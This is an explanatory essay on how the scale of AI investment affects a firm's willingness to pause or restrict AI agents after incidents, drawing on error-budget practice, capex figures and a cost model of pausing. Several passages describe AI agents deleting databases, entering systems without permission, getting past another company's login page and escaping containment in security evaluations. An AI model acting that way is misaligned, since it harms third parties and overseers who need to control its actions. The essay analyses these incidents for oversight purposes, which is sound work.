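# How the Size of AI Investment Changes a Firm's Tolerance for Deployment Incidents

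## What incident tolerance means and how much firms have committed to AI

Technology firms now sell AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Agents write and run code, change files, send messages and work inside other companies' computers. Some fail in use by taking a service offline, deleting data or entering a system they had no permission to enter. After each failure, the firm behind the agent has to decide whether to leave it running, restrict it or switch it off, and firms are making these decisions while spending record sums on AI. Whether the size of the investment changes how much failure a firm will accept is an open question that theory alone does not settle.

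A large investment in AI gives a firm reasons both to tolerate incidents and to avoid them. The firm loses more revenue for each day that a service is off, and it may still owe its suppliers for the computers. It also has more to lose from an accident, because a bad one can drive away customers, bring in regulators or frighten the investors it depends on. High costs might even lead a firm to welcome a slower pace. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a coordinated slowdown could ease the financial pressure on AI laboratories, though public evidence does not establish that cost lay behind their calls for one. Competition also discourages firms from slowing down. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer and that they could not slow down alone. Those remarks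 concern the development of new models, but a firm that pauses a product already on sale also gives its competitors an advantage, however much it has invested.

### Stated and revealed tolerance

A deployment incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes loss, disruption or unauthorised action. Misbehaviour in a laboratory test does not count, even if it reveals a serious danger, because no customer relies on the system yet and the firm is still deciding whether to release it.

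Incident tolerance is the frequency and severity of incidents a firm accepts before it pauses, restricts or withdraws a system. A single number can't describe both. A firm might accept a short outage every week but withdraw an agent after one leak of medical records. Tolerance can be drawn as a curve *F(s)*, the largest number of incidents a year with damage of at least *s* that the firm will accept without acting. The curve falls as the damage rises, and a more tolerant firm has a higher curve. Investment could raise the curve for minor incidents but not for severe ones, so that a firm accepts more outages but no more leaks.

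Incidents should also be counted relative to the number of tasks. At the same failure rate, a service that carries out ten times as many tasks will have about ten times as many incidents. If the firm does not react to the increase, its tolerance per year has risen tenfold, but its tolerance per task has not changed. Investment usually increases use, so anyone who compares raw incident counts before and after a spending boom will tend to see rising tolerance even where engineers have held the failure rate steady.

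Some firms write down a limit in advance, in a reliability target, a customer contract or a safety policy. That is their stated tolerance. Their revealed tolerance is the one that their conduct implies once something has gone wrong. If a firm's policy promises to halt any agent that reads customer files without permission, and the firm keeps the agent running after three such events, its revealed tolerance is higher than its stated one. Outsiders can look for these signs:

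- Tighter permissions. The system keeps running but loses some of its powers, such as the power to delete files without a person's approval.
- Rollback. The firm puts an earlier version back into service.
- Pause. The firm switches the system off, for everyone or for some users, until it has a fix.
- Withdrawal. The firm ends the product or leaves a market for good.
- Time to disclosure. This is the gap between the day the firm learns of an incident and the day it tells the people affected or the public.

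Changing a system's permissions usually costs a firm little and withdrawing the system costs it a great deal, so the firm's response roughly indicates how seriously it took the incident. Slow disclosure is harder to interpret, because managers may have thought the incident minor, still been investigating, or feared the publicity.

A firm's conduct is also an imperfect guide to its tolerance because outsiders see only the incidents that come to light. A firm that reports one incident and pauses looks strict even if it let nine others pass without reporting them. Failing to pause does not always mean a firm is tolerant, since it has no reason to stop the service if an engineer can repair the fault in ten minutes.

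### Costly but recoverable failures

A costly but recoverable failure causes more than trivial damage, but someone can repair or pay for that damage, and the failure threatens neither the firm's survival nor many lives.

A twenty-minute chatbot outage is a trivial failure because users can wait or open a rival's product. Longer interruptions are also common. Ookla, a company that measures network performance, identified 51 days of pronounced disruption to AI platforms in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of them, which IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes to rapid adoption and scaling.

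Suppose a retailer asks a coding agent to tidy up its servers and the agent deletes the live order database. Engineers restore the previous night's backup, but the retailer loses a day of orders, its staff spend a week phoning customers, and the agent's maker pays compensation. This failure is costly but recoverable, and recoverable failures can be much larger. On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS, the Amazon cloud division that provides infrastructure for AI services, led to more than 315,000 reports of disruption in the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc. The fault was in a cloud database's addressing system, not an AI model, and Amazon's cloud business has kept growing since.

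A failure would be catastrophic if, for example, an AI agent with access to a power grid's controls cut electricity to a region's hospitals for several days in winter, causing deaths that no payment could reverse.

The size of the investment is most likely to matter in the middle category. Hardly any firm would withdraw a product over twenty minutes of downtime, and after a disaster the authorities would probably make the decision for it. When an agent deletes a database, the firm has a real choice. Whether a failure belongs in this category also depends on who has to recover from it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could easily absorb a $50 million loss, but the same loss could bankrupt a software company that had trusted the agent with its records. A seller can therefore class a failure as recoverable when its customer could not recover from it.

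### Four meanings of "size of investment"

Reports on AI spending run together four quantities that can affect a decision in different ways.

The first is money already spent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have put $1.1 trillion into capital expenditure since 2023, according to a Financial Times count reported in Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last, here mostly chips and the buildings that house them. Only part of it is sunk cost, meaning money that no later decision can recover, because a firm can rent out its chips or use them for other work. The rest keeps its value for varying lengths of time. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) includes remarks from Alphabet that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking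 equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and the remainder on data centres, which last between seven and 40. A manager who considered only future consequences would ignore sunk cost when deciding whether to pause a faulty agent, but actual managers may find that difficult.

Committed spending is money a firm must pay in future by contract, whether or not it uses what it pays for. It reduces how long the firm can afford to pause an AI system, because the payments continue while the system earns no revenue. It does not, strictly, change the comparison between pausing and continuing, since the firm owes the money either way.

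Spending plans are not binding. A firm can cut them after a bad quarter or a serious accident, or for more routine reasons. Microsoft, for example, lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A plan can still affect how a firm responds to an incident if investors have agreed to finance it because they expect fast growth, since a long pause would interrupt that growth and a scandal might end it.

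Any of these sums can also be compared with a firm's free cash flow, which is the cash its operations generate minus its capital expenditure. A firm with plenty of free cash flow can pay for a month's pause itself. One that already spends more than it takes in must draw on savings or seek more money from lenders and shareholders just after an accident.

### The sums in late 2026

The four largest spenders plan a combined $720–740 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge* cites Goldman Sachs figures that put the 2025 total at $405 billion, which makes the increase about 80%. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely for 2027. The table combines Fitzgerald's list of 2026 plans with quarterly results from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet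 Yicai. The report cautions that the companies do not all define these measures in the same way.

| Firm | Capex planned for 2026 | Capex, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220bn | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $170bn | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn |
| Meta | $135–145bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |

Negative free cash flow is new for some of these companies. Alphabet's first cash burn on record came to light only in July, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026). Oracle, a smaller cloud company, went negative before the others and expects to turn positive again in 2028. AI does not fully explain these cash flows. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine in the third quarter and built up stocks of the AI chips it sells, while Microsoft's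 surplus is partly due to those late deliveries. These firms are not short of money. Meta, for example, holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips (2026) in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. But Phillips also observes that the boom now depends on capital markets, and investors have begun to show some doubt.

Firms' contractual commitments are much larger than their annual spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026, The Next Web). Future leases make up $1.3 trillion of this and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it had committed a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

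That total is a poor measure of how much the firms have committed to AI. It mixes orders due within months with leases that run for 30 years, and it includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. It also leaves out existing leases and debt, as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out. A similar count by Morgan Stanley in August, which added the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, also came to about $3 trillion in obligations that do not yet appear on balance sheets. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes that the parties could in theory renegotiate those obligations, so the contracts are less rigid than the word "committed" suggests.

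The reported value of a computing contract can be much larger than the amount a firm is bound to pay. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought the AI developer xAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the contract's value over three years. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia processors, with a reduced fee for the first two months. After an initial three months, however, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic was committed for only about six months. At the full rate, that comes to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the reported value.

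The two companies have since changed the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing shows payments of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. That is more than double the previous monthly bill. Either company can still leave with 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the binding period is still measured in months.

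### Developers, cloud companies and buyers

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which train models and sell access to them, have made commitments that are very large relative to their income. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, against revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate, compared with roughly three for Meta. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year and its payments are spread over about two decades. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) also identifies $213.8 billion in arrangements that are conditional on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination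 rights.

An AI developer has little other income if its models are offline. A week without any sales would cost Anthropic about $1.3 billion at its third-quarter rate, and it would still owe some of its computing bills (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Computing and infrastructure took 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Few incidents would require Anthropic to stop everything, though, and the law gives its directors some room to accept a loss because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

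Cloud companies rent out computing power. The largest have invested more in absolute terms than any AI developer, but they also have more ways to use their capacity. If Amazon withdrew one of its own agents, the chips that ran it could serve other customers of AWS, its cloud business, which took in $46 billion in the third quarter from a wide range of computing services. For such a firm, the cost of pausing one product depends more on how much capacity would sit idle than on the total investment.

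Companies that buy AI, such as banks, retailers and software firms, usually have far less at stake. In the twelve months to September 2026, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in revenue, and about 11,900 each brought in $100,000 or more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic, which owes money for its computers, with its customers, who can leave at any time. A buyer's main investment may be in retraining or cutting staff and rebuilding software around the agent, and little of that appears in any published total.

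Many firms fit more than one description. Alphabet develops models, rents out computers and uses its own agents. SpaceX trains its Grok models in the same data centres it rents to Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus presents the short notice period as an advantage, because the company can take the capacity back for its own projects.

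## How software operations set an acceptable failure rate

Companies that run large websites and cloud services set formal limits on failure long before AI agents came on the market. Many follow site reliability engineering (SRE), a method from Google in which the software engineers who run a service agree in advance with its developers how often it may fail. The agreed figure is their tolerance for the most ordinary kind of incident, a service that responds too slowly or not at all.

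The method is a response to a conflict between developers and reliability engineers. Managers judge developers by how fast they release new features and reliability engineers by how rarely the service breaks. *(Un)Reliability Budgets* (Roth, 2015) lists what the two groups argue about at Google, including how much to test, how often to release and how long to try a new version on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Roth, a reliability engineer there, wanted both sides to accept a number beforehand, so that the result would not depend on who negotiated better.

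### Why Google rejects a target of 100%

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, treats perfect reliability as a waste of money. Each further improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. The cost includes duplicate machines and the time of engineers who could have built something customers would notice. Customers also gain less from each improvement. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. By Google's measurements, internet providers lose between 0.01% and 1% of requests, so users can't distinguish a very rare fault in the service from a fault in their connection.

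A service that never failed would also have to stop changing. According to Google's *Implementing SLOs*, new features, security patches and new hardware cause more outages than anything else. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

Google therefore treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. If a team greatly exceeds its target, Roth takes this as a sign that the team is avoiding risks or has bought too many machines. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) describes the extreme case of Chubby, an internal Google system that helps other programs coordinate. Chubby failed so rarely that teams built services that could not work without it. Google now shuts it down on purpose in any quarter when real failures have not brought its availability down to the target.

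This reasoning predates the AI spending boom, so a firm's willingness to accept some outages is not by itself evidence that investment in AI has made it more tolerant of them.

### The error budget step by step

The team first chooses a measure, called a service level indicator. It is usually the number of good events divided by the total number of events. For a website, a good event might be a request that the server answers without an error, or one it answers within a tenth of a second.

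The next step is to set the service level objective (SLO), the target share of good events. Google recommends setting it at the level above which almost all users are content with the service's reliability. The product manager must agree that this level is good enough for users, the developers must agree to act if the service falls below it, and the reliability engineers must agree that they can meet it without exhausting themselves.

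The error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

*error budget = (1 − SLO) × total time or total requests*

An SLO of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Google usually counts requests instead of minutes, because its services run in many places and rarely go down everywhere at once.

| SLO | Failure allowed in 30 days | Failures allowed in 3 million requests |
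|---|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes | 30,000 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 300 |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds | 30 |

If the budget is 3,000 failures, an outage that causes 1,500 uses half of it. Developers can keep releasing new versions and taking risks with them while some of the budget remains. Once it is used up, releases stop until the service is back within its target.

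How long a team stops releasing changes after exceeding its error budget depends on the period the budget covers. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, compare calendar months with a rolling period covering the last 30 days. Under the calendar rule, a team that exceeds its budget on the first of the month waits four weeks, while one that exceeds it on the 28th may hardly wait at all. They prefer the rolling period because customers still remember an outage after the month ends.

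A release freeze stops changes to a service but leaves it running, so customers keep using the version whose failures used up the error budget. A freeze makes sense when new releases cause most of the failures, but it does not protect anyone from a dangerous fault in an AI agent already in use. The firm would have to restrict the agent or switch it off, and the basic error budget has no rule for that.

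### Google's example policy

Thurgood sets out a complete policy for an imaginary mobile game whose servers receive new code every day. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except for security fixes and "P0" issues, until the game is within its SLO again. P0 is the highest priority of bug, for which staff drop everything else.

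The team must also turn from new features to reliability work if its own code or a mistake in its procedures used up the budget. It may carry on with features if the failures came from a company-wide network problem, test traffic, or a service belonging to another team that has already frozen its own releases. It may also do so if the errors counted against the budget but no user noticed them.

If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority (P0) task to address the root cause. For a service with a million requests over the four weeks and a 99.9% target, the threshold is 200 failed requests. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must make the problem a top priority in its plan for the next quarter. The chief technology officer settles disagreements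 about the calculation or about what to do.

### What extra reliability is worth

To choose between two targets, Google compares the cost of the stricter one with the revenue it would save. Its example is a service that earns $1 million and considers moving from 99.9% to 99.99%:

*value = revenue × increase in availability = $1,000,000 × 0.0009 = $900*

If the improvement costs less than $900, the firm should make it. If it costs more, the firm should accept the extra failures.

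The calculation does not include capital the firm has already spent, so the answer is $900 whether the data centre cost $10 million or $10 billion. It does include revenue and the future cost of improving reliability. A service that earned $10 billion would gain $9 million from the same improvement. If investment in AI increases sales, the method therefore favours a stricter target, provided that the cost of reliability grows more slowly than revenue.

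This calculation works best where a failed request loses a known amount of money, as in online advertising. Google's example assumes that every request has equal value. The calculation leaves out customers who leave for good after a failure and the damage a failure does to customers. If a coding agent earns its maker $1 per task and one of its mistakes costs a customer $100,000, preventing that mistake would be worth $1 under this calculation.

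### Where investment can still enter

Managers have to choose a reliability target before anyone can compute an error budget, and they choose it partly on business grounds. Google asks what users expect, whether they pay, what competitors offer and how closely the service is tied to revenue. For office software that other companies rely on every day, it might promise 99.9% availability each quarter, with contractual penalties for missing that target and a stricter target internally. When Google acquired YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for the site than for its office software, because YouTube was growing fast and new features mattered more. An AI firm that has raised money on the promise of rapid growth could make the same argument for its agents.

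Teams can also change the target later. Google says a team that has trouble launching features may loosen its SLO. In its guidance on setting SLOs, Google also recommends loosening a target the team has missed if customers are still satisfied. This makes sense when the original target was stricter than anyone needed, but it also gives managers who want a launch a legitimate way to get one.

GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* shows how one company handles such pressure. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, sets a standard target of 99.95%, or about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days, regardless of a team's size or product priorities. A team can ask for a temporary exception when its highest priority is "a significant business goal" and the reliability of the whole site is not directly affected. A product director and a senior infrastructure manager must approve each exception,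 and the team must set a review date. One group has a target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure, so that it can concentrate on long-term work to let the platform grow. GitLab therefore raised its tolerance for the sake of future growth, but by a modest amount and in one small part of the product.

Some firms let managers override a freeze. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet" that lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze, for example because the company has a conference coming up. They want its use to be rare and burdensome, with a postmortem every time. Google concedes that the whole arrangement depends on whether reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

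None of these documents lists money already spent as a reason for leniency. But a firm that wanted to protect a large investment could use any of these routes without breaking its own rules. Outsiders would see at most a new target or an approved exception, with a stated business reason.

### How often teams enforce a freeze

There is little evidence on how firms enforce SLOs. McCoy and Forsgren's report, a collaboration between Google and the publisher O'Reilly, covers 572 professionals with an interest in software development and operations. Of these, 46% used SLOs, and 90% of those users said they took some action after missing a target. The most common answer was internal action without disciplinary measures, which 73% chose and 55% gave as their only response. That could mean a release freeze or a meeting, and the report gives no separate figure for freezes. Only 12% said that exceeding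 the error budget led them to review their SLOs. The answers are respondents' own accounts of their employers and date from 2020 at the latest.

Written policies suggest that strict freezes are unusual. At GitLab, a team that exceeds its error budget must commit to improving reliability, and feature work becomes "secondary" but does not stop. Further restrictions are possible only after the team has been over budget for three months in a row. GitLab's teams began receiving reports on their budgets in 2021, and the company later asked them, in *Internal Feedback*, whether they had managed to use them in planning at all.

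Google's engineers call a freeze a last resort. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a team first try devoting half its time to reliability, buying spare capacity or appointing someone to investigate. If one outage uses a month's error budget in a day, the rolling rule would freeze releases for a month, which they accept may be too much in practice. Freezes can also cause failures, because developers who keep writing features accumulate untested changes. Google has seen services break in the week after a holiday freeze, when all those changes reach users together.

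More recent figures reveal little about how firms enforce their error budgets. In a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 67% of reliability engineers said they were already responsible for monitoring AI models, but this does not mean they have the power to stop them. It is impossible to tell whether firms with more at stake enforce their budgets less without knowing how many freezes teams declared and how many their managers overrode.

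### Why counting requests works badly for agents

Google recognises that some failures should not be counted together, and gives the example of an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly, but if one user's private contacts appear on another user's screen, Google thinks it appropriate to take down the entire service. Both faults use the same amount of the error budget per request, so an engineer has to judge their severity separately.

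The gap between the mildest and worst failures is wider with AI agents, because an agent can change things as well as display them. An agent that handles a million tasks a month with a 99.9% success target is allowed 1,000 failures. Formatting 1,000 dates wrongly would use up this error budget, but formatting 500 dates wrongly and deleting a customer database would use only about half of it.

If an agent deletes the wrong database, the deletion might not count as a failure. In Google's worked example, only responses with a server error code are failures, and all others are successes. The server handles the deletion as a valid command, so someone has to check what the agent did for the failure to be recorded.

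One remedy is to set a separate target for destructive actions, much as Google sets different targets for paying and free users. Such a target is hard to verify because these events are rare. If an agent completes a million independent tasks without deleting anything it shouldn't, that only shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about three in a million. At ten million tasks a month, that could still mean up to about 30 wrongful deletions.

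Failures can also affect many users at once. Suppose 1,000 customers use an agent every day, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 28 occur in four weeks, which is the number a 99.9% target allows. If they all come from a fault in a shared model, nearly every four-week period will have no failures, but when the fault occurs, all 1,000 customers will be affected on the same day, using about 36 times the four-week budget. The long-run average is the same in both cases, but in the second the team gets no warning from the budget.

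Safeguards are also weaker when agents share a model. When one agent checks another's work and each makes a mistake one time in 100, an error would get through one time in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying failure rates this way, because experiments have found that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

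Bunched failures also make progress hard to judge. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but when the researchers allowed for events varying more than chance would predict, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement. A firm that skipped this correction could give an agent more freedom because of an apparent improvement that was only noise.

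Request counts also leave out people who never made a request. Google tells teams to decide who their users are and defines them as "the people whose happiness you are optimizing". If an agent gets past another company's login page to finish a job, the customer receives the result and the firm records a success, but the other company has suffered a break-in. Pan and colleagues cite similar incidents in security evaluations, where agents got around their containment and affected real systems. The owners of those systems were not users of the agents, so no SLO would have counted their losses. The advice to loosen a missed target when customers are satisfied suits a photo site, but it would be dangerous for an agent that can harm other companies.

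### Measures and budgets for agents

Researchers have begun to measure agents' reliability separately from their ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the agents' tools and asked the agents how confident they were. They measured how consistent an agent's outcomes were on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails the same tasks every time can have the same overall success rate as one that fails at random, but a firm can prevent only the first kind of failure by keeping the agent away from those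 tasks.

Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, and many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request. Safety results were better. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service test far less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

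Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, and they keep the result out of their overall reliability score so that good behaviour elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. They count a high-severity violation as 1 and a low-severity one as 0.25, but deleting a database is surely far more than four times as bad as giving a clumsy reply. They also used another language model to judge violations, and they tested agents on only two sets of tasks, which cover little of what agents do at work.

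*AgentSLA* (2025) found no established formal way to write a service level agreement (a contract containing SLOs) for an AI agent, partly because the industry had not agreed on how to define an agent's quality. It proposes a language for specifying these agreements and adds characteristics specific to agents to an international standard for software quality.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) adapts the error budget to AI agents. The budget covers an agent's decisions instead of requests, and invented or unauthorised actions, policy breaches and cost overruns count against it along with ordinary failures. A target of 99.9% over 100,000 decisions allows 100 bad ones. While plenty of the budget remains, the firm may let the agent do more by itself. As the budget runs down, more decisions go to a human for review, and once it is used up, the firm stops expanding the agent's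 powers.

This design fixes one weakness of the release freeze because it restricts the system that is failing. It would also cost the firm more to enforce, since customers would lose some of the automation they pay for, and managers with revenue at stake would have more reason to ask for exceptions. The design still counts a deleted database as one bad decision, which is why some proposals budget for losses instead. There is no evidence yet that the method works. Telukunta and colleagues studied failure records, commercial tools and public deployments, but did not test whether their budget reduces harm. All 35 deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of their maturity scale.

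Pan and colleagues propose matching the response to the severity of each risk as it arises, from extra logging, to a pause for human confirmation, to isolating the system. They also want firms to repeat the affected tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. An agent's maker may change one of these every few weeks, so a good record over the last four weeks can come largely from a version no longer in use.

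## How investment enters a rational decision to pause

An error budget enforces a limit that managers have already chosen. Whether a large investment should change that limit depends on what a pause would cost the firm and what it would save. The model below compares the two for a firm that cares only about its future profits. Its numbers are invented, so it can show which quantities matter and in which direction, but it does not estimate any real firm's tolerance.

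### The pause model

A firm's AI agent carries out *n* tasks a day. Each task earns a short-run margin *m*, which is revenue minus the costs that stop when the service stops. After an incident, engineers find a fault they can repair if the firm switches the agent off for *d* days and spends *F*. The repair would lower the incident rate by *p* per task for the following *T* days, until a new version replaces the agent. Each incident causes damage *L*. The firm bears a share *s* of this through refunds, compensation and staff time, and customers or outsiders bear the rest.

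The pause costs the firm *d·m·n* in lost margin, plus *F*. The repair prevents *T·n·p* incidents, each of which would have cost the firm *s·L*. Pausing therefore pays when

*T·n·p·s·L > d·m·n + F*

Dividing both sides by *T·n·s·L* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = (*d·m* + *F/n*) / (*T·s·L*)

The firm should pause if the repair would prevent more than *p*\* incidents per task. Below that threshold, the firm makes more money by leaving the fault alone, so a higher *p*\* means a more tolerant firm.

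Suppose the agent handles 1 million tasks a day at a margin of $2 per task, the pause lasts 10 days, and the repair costs $5 million. The repair's benefit lasts 365 days, each incident does $100,000 of damage, and the firm bears half of that damage. The pause then costs $25 million: $20 million in lost margin and $5 million for the repair. Each incident prevented saves the firm $50,000, so to break even the repair has to prevent 500 incidents in the year, or about 1.37 per million tasks.

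Those 500 incidents would also cost other people $25 million. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, its threshold would fall by half, to about 0.7 per million. A full social accounting would also include what customers lose while the agent is off, which would raise the threshold.

The model's simplifications matter little here. It ignores incidents avoided during the pause. Counting them would lower the threshold only to 1.33, even if the repair removed the fault completely. It also assumes that customers never come back with the work they couldn't do during the pause. If they do, the pause costs less and the firm should be stricter.

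At a high enough incident rate, the firm should switch the agent off even if nobody knows how to repair it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) analyses a firm that can stop production temporarily when its price falls below its variable cost (the cost of producing each unit). Expected damage from incidents is a variable cost. With the numbers above, it exceeds the $2 margin once the agent causes more than 40 incidents per million tasks.

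### Why sunk cost and scale nearly drop out

The threshold does not depend on money already spent, such as what the firm paid for its data centres. Committed spending also cancels out, because the firm owes its suppliers the same amount whether the agent is on or off.

The number of tasks also nearly cancels out, because a larger service loses more margin during a pause but also prevents more incidents by pausing. Only the cost of the repair doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

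| Tasks a day | Threshold per million tasks | Incidents a year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.84 | 140 |
| 1 million | 1.37 | 500 |
| 10 million | 1.12 | 4,100 |

A firm with a larger deployment should therefore tolerate slightly fewer incidents per task, although it will tolerate many more in total. This depends on the kind of repair. Engineers can correct a software fault once for all users, but if every risky task needs a human reviewer, the cost grows with the service and the larger firm loses its advantage.

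### How paying for capacity raises tolerance

Investment affects the margin. Suppose each task brings in $2.50, electricity and other running costs take $0.50, and computing capacity costs $1.50. A firm that has not yet built or reserved the capacity avoids all $2.00 of these costs by delaying its launch, so it loses only $0.50 per task. With the other numbers unchanged, its threshold is 0.55 incidents per million tasks.

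Once the firm has built the capacity or signed a binding contract for it, delay no longer saves the $1.50. Each lost task now costs the firm $2.00, and its threshold rises to 1.37. This commitment makes it rational for the firm to be 2.5 times as tolerant of the same fault.

This is compatible with ignoring sunk cost. The firm becomes more tolerant because stopping now saves less, not because it wants its money back, and it would have the same threshold if it had paid twice as much for the same chips. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, an essay that questions how often people commit the sunk cost fallacy, describes a similar case from the 1880s, when Thomas Edison's lamp factory had spare capacity. Edison raised output by 25%, which added only 2% to his costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost of making a lamp. Most of his costs were the same whether he made the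 extra lamps or not, so nearly all of the extra revenue was profit. A day of idle capacity is expensive for an AI firm for the same reason, since the firm loses revenue but avoids few of its costs.

The faults a firm will accept therefore depend on whether it tests an agent before or after reserving computers. If it tests first, it should reject a fault that would cause one incident per million tasks, but if it has already reserved the computers, it should launch with that fault and leave it unrepaired.

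The effect is weaker if the firm has another use for the computers. If it can rent them out during the pause for the equivalent of $0.75 a task, it loses only $1.25 per task and its threshold is 0.96. A cloud company with a queue of customers might recover nearly all of the $1.50, which would bring its threshold back to 0.55. The same applies to an AI developer that is short of computing power and can use the idle chips to train its next model.

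### Franchise value as a restraint

Some incidents cost a firm much more than its share of the damage, because customers lose trust in it or a regulator withdraws its permission to operate. The firm then loses its franchise value. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines this as the present value of the profits a firm expects to earn as a going concern, counting only profits left after it covers all its costs, including the cost of capital.

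Suppose each incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying $1 billion of franchise value. This raises the expected cost of an incident from $50,000 to $150,000 and cuts the original threshold to a third, or 0.46 per million. If the investment created that franchise value, the firm now tolerates a slightly lower incident rate than it did before it paid for capacity. At the same odds, about $750 million of franchise value would offset the effect of the capacity.

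The result depends heavily on the probability that an incident will reduce the firm's value, which nobody knows. OpenAI's confidential June 2026 filing to sell shares to the public valued it at about $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. If each incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out 1% of the value of a firm worth that much, the firm's threshold in the model would be 0.08 per million. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the threshold would be 1.35 per million, almost the same as with no franchise value. Managers who believe that customers forget most incidents will conclude that franchise value is a weak restraint, and they may be right about routine failures.

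Evidence that franchise value restrains firms comes from banking. Demsetz and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary bank that has little capital and poor prospects. Its owners lend to a risky start-up because they will lose little if the loan fails. The start-up then becomes an industry leader and a profitable client, and the owners become cautious because they now have more to lose.

To test this, they followed more than 100 American bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994, for a total of 938 yearly observations. They measured franchise value by comparing the market value of a company's assets with their book value, and risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. A company whose franchise value equalled 5% of its assets was about 18% less risky than a similar one with none. The safer companies held more capital and spread their loans more widely, but they did not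 make fewer loans or avoid commercial lending. An AI firm with a valuable franchise might likewise keep a risky product and protect itself in other ways, such as closer monitoring or larger cash reserves.

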